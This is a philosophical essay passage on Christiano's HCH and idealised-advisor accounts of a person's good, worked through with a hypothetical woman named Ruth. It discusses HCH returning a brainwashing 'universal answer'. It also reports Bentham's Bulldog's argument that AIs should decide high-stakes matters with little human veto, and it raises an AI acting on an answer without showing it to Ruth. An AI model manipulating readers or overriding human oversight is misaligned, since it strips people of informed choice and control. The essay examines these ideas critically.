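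People often catch this sort of drift by instinct. In a discussion of how idealised humans might guide an AI, one participant argued that gut feelings are a safety check on reflection: if a grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, a gut objection is more trustworthy than the theory. Another replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and are unreliable outside it, and suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other. In Ruth's tree, the top node can recoil when she reads that she should stop seeing her sister, but the nodes who traded away the visits could not, because they never saw the result of their trades.

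### Ruth's four complaints

Ruth's complaint that the advisor is somebody else mostly fails against HCH as Christiano defined it, because the copy of her at the top node differs from her by one day and a few pages of reading. The copy might still have interests of her own. If she expects to exist for only a day, she may care more about enjoying that day than about Ruth's next fifty years. She may also conclude that she is living in a simulation and answer differently because of it.

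In practice, the nodes might not be copies of Ruth. Christiano has said that he usually imagines a system trained on the judgement of someone like a Google engineer and used by someone like a visitor to Google's website. The tree would then approximate many copies of the engineer working out what would help Ruth. Her complaint would be true of that tree. But Ruth often takes advice from other people, so the complaint would matter only if the engineer's verdict were supposed to determine her good.

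The objection HCH answers best is that a verdict might not appeal to Ruth. The top node has nearly the same concerns as she does, so whatever attracts one will probably attract the other. Copies of Rosati's blunt woman would lack empathy as much as she does. They might tell her to be gentler because her friends are about to drop her, but not because they themselves minded her friends being hurt. Their advice would fit what she cares about better than an empathetic advisor's could. But they would also be narrow in the way that made Ruth's copies poor judges of the convent.

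It is harder to say whether Ruth could follow the reasons. Galaxy Joe's reasons involve concepts that no human could grasp, whereas someone with Ruth's own abilities wrote every page in her tree. But the nodes could invent terms as they went along. A page might use an idea that takes another thousand pages to explain, and Ruth would find that page nearly as opaque as galaxy Joe's mirrors. The complaint still applies, but in a weaker form, because Ruth could learn the idea if she had a few months to spare.

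The complaint about contempt, as Sobel stated it, doesn't apply to HCH, since no node has known perfection or dreads losing it. But a person can look down on her own life for other reasons. If the designer copied Ruth on an evening when she thought herself worthless, every node would start in that mood. An ideal advisor would at least know that the mood later passed. Copying her when she was calm would be an obvious improvement, but it would also mean that the designer had chosen which Ruth gives the advice.

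### Answers that persuade every reader

So far, this section has treated the nodes as staying much as they were when they started, but what they read might change them. In a comment under Christiano's post, the user cousin_it imagined that HCH might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving that text as their own answer.

Such a text would satisfy the definition of HCH. Let M be Hugh's machine, and let H(q, M) be Hugh's answer to question q when he can consult M. The definition requires that M(q) = H(q, M) for every question. Suppose M returns the universal answer, u, to every question. Hugh consults the machine, reads u, and answers u, so H(q, M) = u = M(q) for every question, even though nobody has thought about any of them.

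The same comment includes a less dramatic example, in which HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy of Hugh could take this on trust from the copy below. In Ruth's tree, the message might be "the convent is best, though I can't explain why". This is harder to dismiss than brainwashing because people do sometimes know things they can't explain, but in this case it may be that no one in the tree ever knew the convent was best.

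Christiano accepted that more than one machine can fit the definition if the chain of questions never ends. He replied that if one of them is bad, people have to work to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method magically finding the right one.

A fixed number of levels helps with this, because a node would then have to write the universal answer herself. She might still find it by searching. A billion nodes searching for the argument that Ruth would find most convincing could easily find one that exploits a weakness in her. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral reasoning without objective moral truths, discusses such cases in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. One is a novel much like the one that turned its readers into egoists. Another is a sweet so delicious that people who ate it would give up all their other values to get more, which might feel to them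 like becoming convinced of a morality about sweets.

Some writers on HCH think that a mild pattern, such as a mood, is more likely to take over than a string of flashing lights that brainwashes its readers. A small copying error could break the string, but a mood can recover from one. Suppose that whenever Ruth reads a note about her future, she writes one whose gloominess is halfway between that of the note and 8 out of 10. A cheerful note that starts at 2 becomes 5, then 6.5, then 7.25, and after nine nodes it stands at 7.99. A despairing note that starts at 10 ends up at 8.00. The top node would receive nearly the same gloom in either case, so the answer to Ruth's question about the convent would mostly reflect her temperament. Good habits could spread in the same way, if careful notes prompted careful replies. How much this matters depends on how deep the tree is and how fast the pattern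 takes hold.

One answer to this worry is that ordinary thinking has the same weakness. People also pass ideas to one another, so if imitations of human researchers would get stuck in a bad pattern, the researchers themselves probably would too. This is partly right, but unlike a human community, Ruth's tree contains only one temperament. In ordinary life, Ruth also carries over far more from one day to the next than a page of notes can hold, including her doubts about what she wrote.

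A node could protect herself by accepting from other nodes only what she could check against her own memories or work out on paper. She could then accept the estimate of a painter's income, but not the one-in-five chance that she would come to love prayer. Christiano wrote that the more guarded the person is, the less capable the whole system will be, but the more likely it is to reflect that person's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could make the system both capable and faithful to her interests. The trees from which Ruth is most likely to learn something new are therefore also the ones most likely to turn her into someone else along the way.

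### Judging from a quiet room

The nodes are ordinary people in very unusual circumstances. A node who has to decide whether Ruth could bear to see less of her sister cannot phone the sister. The node also won't have to sit in the freight office herself if she underestimates how lonely it would be.

Gloor discusses several ways in which such circumstances could distort a person's judgement:

- **Company.** Years of solitary reflection could make someone lonely and bored. Companions would help, but they would also influence the result.
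- **Competition.** With nobody to impress, people might think more honestly. They might also adopt values that they could never summon the motivation to live by.
- **Urgency.** With the outside world on hold, nothing needs doing. Choosing what to care about might feel like writing a long-planned novel, without the desperation that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause.

A node with one day avoids the years of loneliness, but the other two distortions still apply to her. If Ruth's father is ill and the firm needs someone by spring, the node knows this only from her notes. She might weigh it more fairly than Ruth could at his bedside, or she might give it too little weight because she isn't there.

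AI researchers have argued about whether to trust actual people or idealised ones. One said that in many situations he would trust the people actually in the situation more than idealised people who had to reason about it from afar, in safe and familiar surroundings. He mentioned Hitchens's waterboarding and the worry that charities are paternalistic towards those they help. He also pointed out that judgement formed in one kind of situation may fail in another.

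The other side thought real people are in more danger, because power can corrupt them, other people can manipulate them, and they have to deal with strange situations before they are ready. The first researcher withdrew his claim when the other side pointed out that idealised people could choose to have the same experiences.

He need not have withdrawn it in the case of HCH, because the reply depends on the idealised people being free to go and get the experience. The usual node has one day to answer a question and cannot leave the room. Another problem arises if a developer approximates HCH by training models to imitate Ruth. The models may predict her imperfectly, and the nodes would then be slightly worse judges than she is. Only their surroundings and their numbers could compensate for that.

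The real Ruth isn't fully in the situation either, since she has not spent twenty years in the convent. She can, however, see her father's face when she tells him she would rather paint, and she can stay with the nuns for a week. If she chooses badly, she will find out and may be able to leave. But she has to decide at a dinner table where both her parents want her to say yes to the firm, and a few hours in a quiet room might help her.

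### Who decides when to stop

Gloor divides procedures for working out one's values into an environment (what a person has available) and a strategy (how they use it). His favourite environment is a comfortable place, such as a mansion on a lake, with a superintelligent AI advisor that tries to be neutral about values. The person can run experiments with simulated copies of themselves, who can report back. The person stays in charge and decides when to finish.

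He also counts HCH as a procedure of this kind. Its environment is a set of people in boxes who divide up and answer questions, and its strategy is how they do this, perhaps guided by a manual. For contrast, he describes a questionnaire in which an AI asks a fixed series of yes-or-no questions and then assigns the person a set of values, like a personality quiz. He would not want to use it, though he sees that a designer could make it reliably avoid fanatical results.

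| | Mansion on a lake | HCH | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The person | The nodes, perhaps with a manual | The AI |
| When reflection stops | When the person decides | When the top node's time runs out | After the last question |
| A likely failure | The person loses their way | The top node commits herself in a hurry | The person doesn't understand the result |

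The mansion's freedom has its own dangers. A guest who asks for an experiment on pleasure might spend centuries in it and forget what they came for. Or the endless options might disorient them so much that they settle on some set of values just to be finished. A deadline prevents the centuries of pleasure but makes a rushed commitment more likely, since the top node has to write something down before her day ends.

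Someone who reflects with an open mind has to start forming convictions at some point, or the reflection will never produce an answer. Gloor thinks that if there were objective moral truths, the right time would be when the person could see them. He doubts that there are any, and concludes that no time is right for everyone. He also asks why someone competent to design a whole procedure for reflection should not be competent to form some convictions before using it. This seems a fair question to put to Ruth, who knows a good deal about sisters and boredom but nothing about how many levels a tree of copies should have.

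The question of where to stop also came up with the ten copies of Ruth who spent a thousand years checking a procedure. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself and finds that asking for a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers feels like a game of naming the largest number. He pictures an army of his copies who cannot move until supervisors arrive to approve each step, though more supervisors could always be added.

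HCH faces a similar regress, because its designer can always add another level or give each node another day. Stopping at ten levels is reasonable if the aim is to get Ruth better advice than she could give herself. Carlsmith likewise does not object to relying on his copies if the process is merely better than the alternatives, or one he would be happy to defer to. But if the output is supposed to make something valuable, any mistake that a larger process would have caught becomes part of what is valuable.

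### Whether to accept a strange conclusion

A long enough process of reflection may well produce conclusions that look bizarre. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should accept this. He thinks that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions once they have proved themselves, and that these AIs should reason carefully about morality and sometimes change their values as a result. He is writing about what is morally right on the scale of galaxies, but he has to answer much the same complaint as Ruth's. Some people care about particular things, such as preserving forests, rather than about whatever turns out to be best.

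One of his replies is that people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they reflected more. His example of a poisoned drink is persuasive for the same reason as the bleach case, but it gives much less support to a conclusion whose appeal nobody can explain to the person who is supposed to act on it.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that values will drift a long way over time unless people lock in present ones, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced every later society to share theirs. So a future that looks alien to us is not a special drawback of letting AIs decide. This is a fair comparison, and Ruth's case is similar, because any of the three lives will change what she wants. But knowing that she will change anyway doesn't help her decide which change to welcome.

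His most practical suggestion is a deal in which people would keep the region around Earth and run it by familiar values, while the AIs used the rest of the universe for whatever was best. This might satisfy most people's concerns about morality. Ruth couldn't make a similar deal, because she has only one life and nothing comparable to give away.

To those who believe in moral facts but don't care about them, he replies that a true moral claim, by definition, describes something they should care about. Many philosophers would accept this about morality, whose demands can apply to people who would rather ignore them. It is much less plausible about a person's own good if Railton is right that this good must be able to engage them. If a conclusion does not move Ruth even when she is calm and well informed, it might still be a correct account of her duty, but an internalist will deny that it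 could be a correct account of what is good for her.

Gloor gives a different reason for caution. He compares complete moral outlooks to mountains, and imagines someone who can see several, none uniquely correct, and has already found their own. If that person returns to open-ended reflection, they risk giving up something they care about for a result that is no more correct. Someone to whom the choice still feels arbitrary doesn't face that risk. At twenty-two, Ruth is closer to the second person. If she had been painting happily for thirty years, she would have more reason to resist the same advice from the same tree.

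Bentham's Bulldog agrees that following an AI after just any process of reflection could be disastrous. He first wants evidence that the AI is good at philosophy, perhaps from a survey of professional philosophers. Once he has that evidence, he sees little point in letting people overrule the AI, because the conclusions they rejected would tend to be the ones that corrected their worst mistakes. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a beginner can check Carlsen's skill by counting his wins. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects and leaves that problem to a later essay.

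### A definition or an advisor

Ruth's position depends on what she uses HCH for. If HCH defines her good, she is mistaken by definition if she refuses to join the firm. Her horror at losing her sister counts only if the nodes have already taken it into account. If a node happened to write a universal answer, that text would determine what was good for her, and she could not appeal to anything outside the tree to show that it had gone wrong.

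If HCH is only an advisor, she can reject its verdict. She can ask to see the pages about her sister, consult a second tree whose copies date from a different week, or decide that a billion copies of her with the same blind spots have missed something. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. What he would become under certain conditions was one more fact about him, and he still had to choose how to respond to it.

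An AI that acted on the top node's answer without showing it to Ruth would take this choice away. Showing it to her may not be enough, because a text that made every copy of Ruth repeat it would do the same to Ruth. She could protect herself by asking for a one-word answer (convent, painting or business). One word probably couldn't brainwash her, but it would give her no reasons, so she would again be following advice she couldn't examine. She might do better to ask for one page of reasons and have her sister read it first, since her sister is not a copy of Ruth, though her sister has an interest in the outcome.
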